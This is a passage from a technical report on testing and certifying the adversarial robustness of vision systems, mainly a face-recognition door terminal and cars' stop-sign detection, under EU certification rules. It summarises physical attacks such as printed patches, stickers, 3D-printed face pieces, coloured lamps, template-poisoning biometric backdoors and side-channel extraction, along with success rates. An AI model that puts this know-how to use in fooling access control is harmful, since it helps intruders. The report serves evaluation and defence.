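The rule of three limits the success rate of the attacks in the sample, whereas an intruder will use the best attack he can find. The car tests show how far apart these can be. For the stop sign, the researchers used three published methods, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each pattern on two public networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One of the cars gave these results:

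| Method | Success against other networks in the original paper | Pattern from YOLO v5 | Pattern from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A laboratory that tested one of the six patterns at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the weakness. Testing three at random would still have left a one-in-five chance. FTE, the method with the best published record, would have been a worse choice because it never fooled any of the cars. Repeating the FTE test 3,000 times would have given a very low upper limit on FTE's success rate but no information about RP2.

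Statistics cannot close this gap, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the attacks an intruder might devise. The laboratory has to rely on adaptive attacks and checks that each attack was strong enough. The certification body should therefore judge a result of "no openings" mainly by how the laboratory designed its attacks.

Test conditions limit the result in the same way. The cars approached the signs at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the failed attacks are little evidence of what would happen at dusk or at normal road speeds. The obvious conditions are also not always the most dangerous. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes face stickers that hardly ever fooled the network ArcFace when the wearer looked straight at the camera. The researchers concluded that a normal head pose may not give the highest success rate. A laboratory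 that tested only people facing the terminal could miss an angle at which the attack succeeds.

### From a file to a printed object

An attack that succeeds when software receives the altered image as a file often fails when a camera photographs that image. *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* (2019) reports tests of five digital attacks on software that detects fake faces. The attacks that refined the image step by step succeeded every time when the software received the image files. When a camera photographed the altered images, nearly all of the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, and none reached 50%.

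Other experiments have found similar losses. In the face-sticker study, the stickers' impersonation success was on average 50% lower in physical tests than in digital ones, and a rival attack using printed eyeglass frames worked digitally but failed when people wore the frames. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches reduced object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed copies reduced it only to 0.90. Printing changed the colour of more than 99% of the pixels, and pixel values also varied from moment to moment during filming.

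Most of these failures involved patterns that nobody had designed for a camera, so they do not show that physical attacks are harmless. The anti-spoofing researchers later built an attack that accounted for the second photograph, and it worked. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) isolates the cause more directly. Its patches appeared on a screen, and when the researchers left out the step that simulates changes in colour and contrast, the real-world success rate fell to zero.

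Some attacks work almost as well printed as they do digitally. *RSTAM* (2022) tested face masks made on a pocket-sized printer against five commercial face-recognition systems. With the wearer in one position, the similarity scores were not much lower than for the digital masks, and two versions scored higher in print against one of the systems. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports consistently high success after printing and in real scenes.

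The result closest to the door terminal comes from *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023). Volunteers wore 3D-printed pieces on their faces and impersonated other people to two commercial recognition services, a mobile phone and an automated access control system. The terminal's claim covers only glasses, patches and paper masks, so an intruder wearing a 3D-printed piece could open the door without contradicting that claim. The manufacturer should add 3D-printed items to the claim, or the buyer should notice that they are missing.

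Digital results are also a poor guide to which physical attacks will work. *REAP* (Hingun, 2022) presents a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real photographs, adding a patch to each sign with the correct angle and lighting. Success in simpler simulations did not predict success in this more realistic test, and patches seemed less dangerous than earlier work had suggested. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports nearly invisible changes to a stop sign that worked in only three of four real-world cases, and the researchers could not explain the difference from their digital results.

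A laboratory can bring its tests closer to the conditions of use before it prints a patch. The method in *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real place from photographs and tests whether one fixed patch keeps working as the viewing conditions change. For the door terminal, this would help the laboratory choose the five positions and two light levels for the final test at the door.

### Metrics that miss the harm

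A robustness score is useful to a buyer only if devices with better scores resist attackers better. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Umeå University), Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are "poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". In the supporting experiments, Meyers and two co-authors ran many digital attacks and defences on versions of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, using benchmark images. They measured accuracy on altered and unaltered images, running time, and the number of wrong answers per second.

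A defence that reduced failures under one attack did not consistently do so under other attacks or other measures of distance. This is good evidence that a defence's score against one attack is a poor predictor of its score against another. It is only indirect evidence about physical attacks, because the experiments compare only digital attacks.

Meyers prefers to measure failures per second because safety standards limit failures over time. For continuously operating systems whose failure could injure or kill someone, the thesis puts the limit below 10⁻¹¹ failures per second. By the rule of three, a test would have to run without failure for about 9,500 years to show that a system meets this limit. Meyers therefore treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use. This is reasonable for failures caused by dust or lens flare if the attack is strong, but an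 intruder with a better attack could exceed the bound.

Failures per second also depend on how fast the network processes images. A network that misreads 1% of images makes ten errors a second at 1,000 images a second, and one error every ten seconds at ten images a second. By this measure the slower network looks a hundred times safer, although an intruder has the same chance of being misread in each image.

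A device can pass a small-perturbation test and still fail against a plain sticker. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a terminal's similarity score depends on 400 pixels around the eyes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and that changing one of these pixels by the full range moves the score by 0.002. A stranger scores 0.3, and the door opens above 0.6. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255, he can raise the score by at most 400 × 0.002 × 8/255, or about 0.025. The laboratory could therefore prove that no change of this size opens the door.

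Now the stranger covers the same 400 pixels with a plain sticker that changes each one by half the range, in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 400 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the door opens. Real networks are much more complicated, but the two tests differ in the same way.

Simple attacks have been effective against face recognition. In the competition run by Tremoço and colleagues, a grid of black lines did more damage than the gradient attacks. According to *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), coloured light from an ordinary adjustable lamp can easily disrupt face recognition. The door terminal's claim specifies the light's brightness but not its colour, so the laboratory could complete the test plan without trying a red lamp.

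Resistance to patches does not guarantee resistance to small changes. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on several networks that plan a car's path. The planner that best resisted patches lost only 10.2% of its driving score on one recorded drive but remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks.

The same experiments show the value of measuring harm directly. On the full set of drives, a patch raised one planner's rate of near-collisions from 4.9% to 22.8% of cases. On the single drive, however, no planner left the road or drove the wrong way, so a tester who counted only those two outcomes would have recorded no effect.

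A laboratory can measure how well a small-perturbation score predicts a product's resistance to physical attacks by running both tests on the same networks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes a suitable experiment, which uses eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers to attack networks hardened against small perturbations. The paper also cites earlier work in which such hardening did protect against realistic attacks, so the laboratory should measure the relationship for each type of product.

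### The tested network and the finished product

Software around the network can change the result as much as the network does. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for one second, and still had it in memory a minute later if they had not yet passed it. An attack that hides a stop sign from such a car must work throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

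Suppose that the car has m opportunities to memorise a sign, and that an attack works with probability x each time. Hiding the sign succeeds with probability xᵐ, and faking one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 50% and m is 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this idea to printed stop signs outdoors, using research networks that the attacker knew fully:

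| Hiding attack | Average success per camera image | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost every time at distances above 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have seen the sign and remembered it. Averaging success over individual images can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. By that average, SIB's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its fake sign, but over a whole approach the fake sign succeeded 87.6% of the time, almost twice as often as the hiding attack.

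These estimates treat each opportunity as independent, and memory does not explain all the results on real cars. The only car that the attacks fooled had this kind of memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs on the cars, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but those papers tested different networks and counted success differently. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against a commercial car system. These results show that production systems can be vulnerable, and that a result for one car should not be applied to another.

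Other parts of a vehicle can also prevent an error from affecting how it drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made the detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the car. Besides the detector, the full system included object tracking, path planning and vehicle control.

For the door terminal, the comparable choice is how many camera images must match. Suppose a patch fools the network on 10% of images and the terminal takes five images per attempt. If the images were independent, the patch would succeed in 41% of attempts when one match opens the door, but in only one of 100,000 when all five must match. Images taken a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so the real difference would be smaller, but a software update that changed this rule could still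 invalidate a good test result.

Image preparation can also weaken an attack or make a test result misleading. In *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) altered digital faces after the software had found and straightened them. A printed pattern would have to survive those steps. Compressing the altered images as JPEG files gave partial protection, though Mahmoudifar warns that non-adaptive tests can overestimate that protection. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a noise-removing step at the front of a network interfered with gradient attacks even though every part of that step had a usable gradient.

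Mahmoudifar also found that making the system accept the wrong person was easier than making it reject the right one. Three of the four networks in the Tremoço competition had shown the opposite. A laboratory therefore cannot infer from another system's results which failure is more likely on the terminal.

The evidence on quantisation is mixed too. Meyers found that networks on cheap 8-bit graphics processors were more robust than those on common 32-bit ones, whereas Shah and colleagues' attacks still worked when moved from a powerful computer to two small boards. Neither result predicts what will happen on the terminal's microcontroller.

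A test with image files cannot reveal attacks on a device's sensors. *AD²* (2026) describes two such attacks on cameras. One uses sound to disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, and the other uses electromagnetic signals to add coloured strips to it. A terminal without a stabiliser would be safe from the first but not necessarily from the second.

A fallback rule can weaken a product as well. Suppose the manufacturer adds a keypad so that employees can enter a PIN when recognition fails. The network is unchanged, but an intruder who has watched someone type a PIN can now get in without fooling the network. The laboratory has to test the product with every fallback the customer will have.

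### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Some researchers object that much of this testing concerns attacks that criminals do not use. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry, could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to attack a real system, and summarised their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or freely query it, and simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical. Most defences against gradient attacks would therefore take a lot of resources and achieve little.

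Collections of "real-world" attacks are limited evidence of the risk to devices in use. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analyse 89 scenarios, some of which come from research papers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds that academics carried out some of the well-known attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who would want to repeat them. It argues that ordinary security measures would largely have dealt with the risk. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

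This is a good argument for trying simple attacks first, but a weaker one against gradient tests on devices. An attacker can buy a door terminal, unlike a company's intrusion detector. The attacker also doesn't need the product's own gradients, since the patterns that fooled the production car came from public neural networks.

A gradient only speeds up the search for a weakness that already exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who runs the same search but chooses changes at random. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can autonomously break published defences, notes that methods without gradients often suffice.

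The main reply is that a certificate can remain valid for five years, and the absence of known attacks today is weak evidence that there will be none in the fifth year. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that defences must also withstand attacks nobody has developed yet, and describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted.

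The objection and the reply partly concern different questions. The objection is about how often attacks happen, which matters to a buyer deciding how much to spend on protection. An attack-potential score does not depend on whether anyone has tried the attack, so the lack of criminal cases is no reason for the laboratory to pass a terminal that a cheap patch can open. But without such cases, the laboratory should not present the failure as evidence that burglars already use these patches.

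### The strongest claim each result supports

The table uses invented results for the door terminal. The first two rows assume independent attempts.

| Result obtained | Strongest claim it supports | Claim often made from it |
|---|---|---|
| No openings in 300 attempts with printed items | With 95% confidence, this mix of items, people and conditions opens the door in at most 1% of attempts | The terminal resists adversarial examples |
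| Three openings in 300 attempts | With 95% confidence, the rate for the same mix is at most about 2.6% | An intruder has a 1% chance |
| 70% robust accuracy with changes of up to 8/255 | The attacks tried left 70% of the test images correctly classified | The terminal withstands 70% of attacks, including stickers |
| A digital attack fools the network | The network has a weakness that may be exploitable through the camera | Anyone can open the door this way |
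| A printed copy of that attack fails | This print failed under the tested conditions | The attack is only theoretical |
| An attack on the bare network fails | This attack failed on that version of the network, with that arithmetic and image preparation | The finished product is safe from it |
| The best extracted copy has 62% fidelity | The laboratory's methods produced no better copy with the effort reported | Nobody can steal the network |
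| A backdoor search finds no trigger | The listed methods found none in this network | The network has no backdoor |
| The easiest working attack scores 15 points | The laboratory found no working attack within the reach of an enhanced-basic attacker | No such attacker can succeed |

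## Keeping a certificate valid as models and attacks change

The door terminal's certificate covers one version and can remain valid for five years. In that time the manufacturer may retrain the network several times, and attackers will get better tools. Retraining can make the certificate's claims false by changing the product, and an easier attack can do so even if nobody has touched the terminal.

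### How much a retrained network can differ

Retraining on the same images rarely gives the same network. D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed much more on distorted ones. This shows that unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of unchanged robustness, although the distortions were not attacks.

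Small changes to training settings can make a model less robust. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), Pang and colleagues report that a slightly different value for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2020), Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust network kept more of its robustness when they retrained only the last layers than when they retrained every layer.

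The effect of compression is harder to predict. Lin, Gan and Han, in *Defensive Quantization* (2019), found that ordinary quantised networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks because the disturbance grew from layer to layer. Meyers's results for 8-bit processors suggested the opposite.

None of these results gives a figure for the terminal, so the laboratory should use the first evaluation to measure how much robust accuracy varies between training runs. The manufacturer could train five networks from different random seeds, and the laboratory could run the same white-box attack on each. If robust accuracy ranges from 44% to 47%, a later version at 40% needs an explanation.

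Later comparisons should use the same images. Suppose robust accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 46% to 43% between versions. If each version was tested on a separate set of images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the drop could be chance. But if both were tested on the same images, and the attack fools only the new version on 80 of them and only the old version on 50, the net loss of 30 images is 2.6 times its standard error (√130, or 11.4), so the new version is probably weaker.

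### Which tests to repeat on the door terminal

The laboratory can decide what to repeat as follows:

1. Compare the hash of the parameter file with the certified one. If it matches and only the threshold has changed, use the first row of the table.
2. If the weights differ, check the layers, the number format and the code that runs the network on the chip. If any of these has changed, use the row for a new architecture.
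3. Check where every training image came from. If there is a new supplier, or images from the web, use the row for a new data source as well.
4. If neither the architecture nor the data source has changed, use the row for new weights.

| Change | Repeat | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Count of openings, recalculated from recorded scores; entry by enrolled volunteers; fidelity of the best copy; backdoor search if the threshold falls | Printed designs, chip measurements, training-data records |
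| New weights, same data | White-box attacks, new printed designs and the full test at the door; backdoor search; fidelity of existing copies; check of the update file | Training-data records, poisoning trial, chip measurements, port checks |
| New data source | Everything for new weights, plus data records, supplier visit and poisoning trial | Chip measurements, port checks |
| New architecture | Everything for new weights, plus poisoning trial, chip measurements and choice of difficult face pairs | Data records if the images are the same, port checks |

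The laboratory can check a new threshold without repeating the test because it recorded a similarity score for every attempt. Suppose the door opened twice in 300 attempts at a threshold of 0.6, and four more attempts scored between 0.55 and 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would give six openings, so the claim would fail. Raising the threshold cannot add openings, but it may lock out employees.

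When a terminal gets new weights, the laboratory can first test it with the glasses it designed for the old network. The terminal fails if they open the door too often. Passing is only weak evidence of security, because an attacker would design new glasses for the new network. The laboratory can reuse the poisoning trial only while the manufacturer's data checks and training procedure stay the same. A new delivery from the existing supplier also needs its own records, since a saboteur at the supplier could have altered it.

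Submitting several retrained versions of a device makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a terminal has a true opening rate of 2%, which gives a single version a 15% chance of passing. If the manufacturer retrains it five times without improving it and submits each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%. The certification body should therefore see the failed versions too.

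### Changes under the EU scheme

Under the European Commission's rules, products sold with reference to a certificate must be "strictly identical" to the certified one. A manufacturer that changes the product and wants to keep the certificate must send the certification body an impact analysis report, which describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on assurance. For a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. For a major change, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing results that still apply, and the certification body may issue a new certificate.

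The European Commission's 2025 amendment defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance. Retraining seems to fit this definition, because its effect on robustness is unknown before testing. The recitals add that even a bug fix can be major if it is unpredictable, and that several minor changes can add up to a major one. A manufacturer that lowered the threshold by 0.01 every month would eventually have to consider the steps together. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives further examples and concentrates on vulnerability analysis.

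The scheme has a faster route if the original certification included a patch management procedure. The manufacturer may then install a patch and must act within five working days, depending on what the patch does:

- If it affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the manufacturer reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it is a predetermined minor change, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate.
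- If it repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the manufacturer may release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

A retrained network that stops a printed patch from opening the door could use the third route. Routine retraining for better accuracy would have to qualify as a predetermined minor change, which is difficult if its effect is unknown beforehand. The manufacturer could propose limits, such as the same architecture, the same data sources and a minimum score on a fixed set of tests, but the certification body would have to accept that any network within those limits is a minor change.

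### Changes under product law

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The manufacturer should also check whether the final text of prEN 18282 requires repeat tests at particular points in the product's life.

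The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) also treats a software update as a substantial modification if it increases the cybersecurity risk. A security update that reduces the risk without changing the intended purpose does not count as a substantial modification. A retrained network could belong to either category, so the manufacturer has to test it to find out which.

The FDA goes furthest in approving changes beforehand. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. A scanner's manufacturer could then retrain its model on images from more hospitals without a new submission, as long as it followed the approved plan. But a retrained model could pass a test of diagnostic accuracy and still be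 easier to fool than the old one, so the plan's tests should include adversarial attacks.

### When the device keeps learning

Some face-recognition systems update a person's template after each successful match, to keep up with changes such as a new beard or glasses. In *Biometric Backdoors* (2020), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic exploited these updates. The attacker shows the system a series of faces that lie between the victim's and his own, and each accepted face moves the template closer to his. When the attacker knew the network, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts.

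A terminal that updates its stored face templates during use may leave the factory identical to the certified one but differ from it a month later. The manufacturer could argue that the learning function is part of the certified product. The security claim would then have to hold for every state the terminal can reach by learning, and a laboratory can test that only if the product limits those states. For example, the terminal could refuse to move a template more than a fixed distance from the original enrolment photograph, and the laboratory could attack the terminal with templates at that limit.

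Continuous learning without such a limit fits none of these arrangements. The EU certificate has no fixed product to refer to, and the AI Act and the FDA accept only changes the manufacturer has defined beforehand. A network that adjusts its weights using images from its camera also lets anyone in front of the camera try to poison it.

### Rescoring the side-channel attack

The side-channel attack originally scored 23 points. If a researcher publishes the probe position, recording settings and analysis software for this chip, a proficient person can finish the attack in a month. The last column covers the case where the software also recovers the network's architecture, so the attacker no longer needs a confidential document.

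| Factor | Original attack | Tool published | Tool also finds the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 23, high | 14, moderate | 11, enhanced-basic |
| Highest level the terminal can pass | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The terminal claims level 3. It still meets that level by one point after the first tool, but not after the second. If an attacker using the first tool finished in a fortnight instead of a month, the total would fall to 12, which is also too low for level 3.

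Once the manufacturer learns of the tool, the European Commission's rules require it to record the potential vulnerability and analyse its impact, including an attack-potential calculation where applicable. If the attack scores 14 points, the weakness is residual and the manufacturer only has to monitor it. If it scores 11, the manufacturer must propose a remedy, such as an update that shuffles the order of the calculations. If no remedy exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. While the manufacturer works on a remedy, the certification body may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or for up to a year in total with the national authority's permission. If it does, the manufacturer must tell its customers.

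The manufacturer calculates the initial score itself, and a total of 14 instead of 13 lets it keep its certificate. The certification body should therefore ask for the reasoning behind any score near a boundary. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) advises manufacturers, laboratories and authorities on applying these rules.

If attacks have improved but the product hasn't changed, the manufacturer can request a reassessment. The same laboratory then repeats the parts of the vulnerability analysis that the new threats affect. The certification body can also start a review, and national authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If 4% were chosen at random each year, a certificate would have only an 18% chance of being checked in five years. A buyer should therefore look at the date of the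 last vulnerability analysis as well as the expiry date.

New rules can also change the score at reassessment. Under the European Commission's amendment, a reassessment normally uses new supporting documents if they took effect before it started. If the EU adopted an AI-specific points table, a reassessment could move an unchanged terminal to another band.

### What AI tools have changed so far

Common Criteria specialists discussed AI-assisted attacks widely in 2026 but have not agreed how to score them. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as a "new topic" under the time needed to find and exploit a software vulnerability. O'Donoghue chairs the group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices.

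O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on a phone's protected processing environment that combined four vulnerabilities. Under the smart-card method, each scores only 6 to 8 identification points on its own. A tool that speeds up the search for each vulnerability would speed up the whole attack. O'Donoghue also warns that the smart-card method suits secrets shared by a class of devices better than devices with individual keys. This objection matters less here because the terminal's network is a shared secret.

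Two officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency say in *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026) that attackers use AI to compare the unpatched and patched versions of a product within minutes, which reveals vulnerabilities and makes patching less effective. An attacker who could read two versions of the terminal's network could similarly look for faces that only the old version misjudges, then visit offices that had not installed the update.

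The laboratory may be unable to use the same AI tools as attackers. *Evolving CC for the AI Era*, a 2026 ICCC talk by Dan O'Loughlin of Qualcomm, argues that site-security rules effectively prohibit cloud AI for the most sensitive material, although evaluators urgently need it. Without such tools, a laboratory could overestimate the time an attacker needs. A good enough language model running on the laboratory's own computers would reduce this error.

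Measurements support part of the concern. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) reports Google's estimate that the mean time to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities is minus seven days, so attackers typically strike before a patch exists. This figure covers conventional software and does not isolate the effect of AI. An EU action plan circulated by the Council of the EU cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete alone doubled within months.

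*AutoAdvExBench* provides the most relevant measurement for neural networks. In its 2025 results, one AI agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark tests digital attacks, not those that use printed glasses or chip measurements, so its results do not justify subtracting a fixed number of points from every attack. The laboratory should instead give a proficient tester current AI tools and record how long the attack on the terminal takes.

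### Continuous assurance and the fixed product

A scheme could keep checking a product instead of testing it once and waiting for the certificate to expire. The ICCC (2025) programme included talks on "continuous assurance", on evaluating only the differences between versions and on monitoring certificates as a service. In ICCC's *From “Certify before Patching” to “Risk and Lifecycle Management”* (2026), Gabor Hornyak of the chip maker NXP describes a shift over the past decade away from the rule that nobody should install a patch before it is certified.

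The objection is that a certificate has to refer to a fixed product. If the terminal changes every month, a buyer cannot know whether the laboratory attacked the installed version. This is a strong objection to certifying only a manufacturer's update process, because a sound process can still produce a weak network. It does not rule out continuous testing if each version has its own number and published result.

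Time is the harder limit. A laboratory can run digital attacks on a new network overnight, but a physical test takes weeks because the laboratory must design and print glasses and test them with ten people. If the manufacturer retrained the network monthly, it would produce 60 versions in five years, and the laboratory could not finish a physical test of one version before the next arrived, nor could it use digital tests as a substitute. Repeating the same automated attacks also lets the manufacturer train its network to resist those particular attacks, so the laboratory needs to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly.

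The manufacturer of the door terminal could release a retrained network twice a year instead of monthly, with a full door test each time. Between releases, the laboratory could try newly published attacks on the certified version. The manufacturer could still release an urgent repair early through the patch procedure, before its test result is available.
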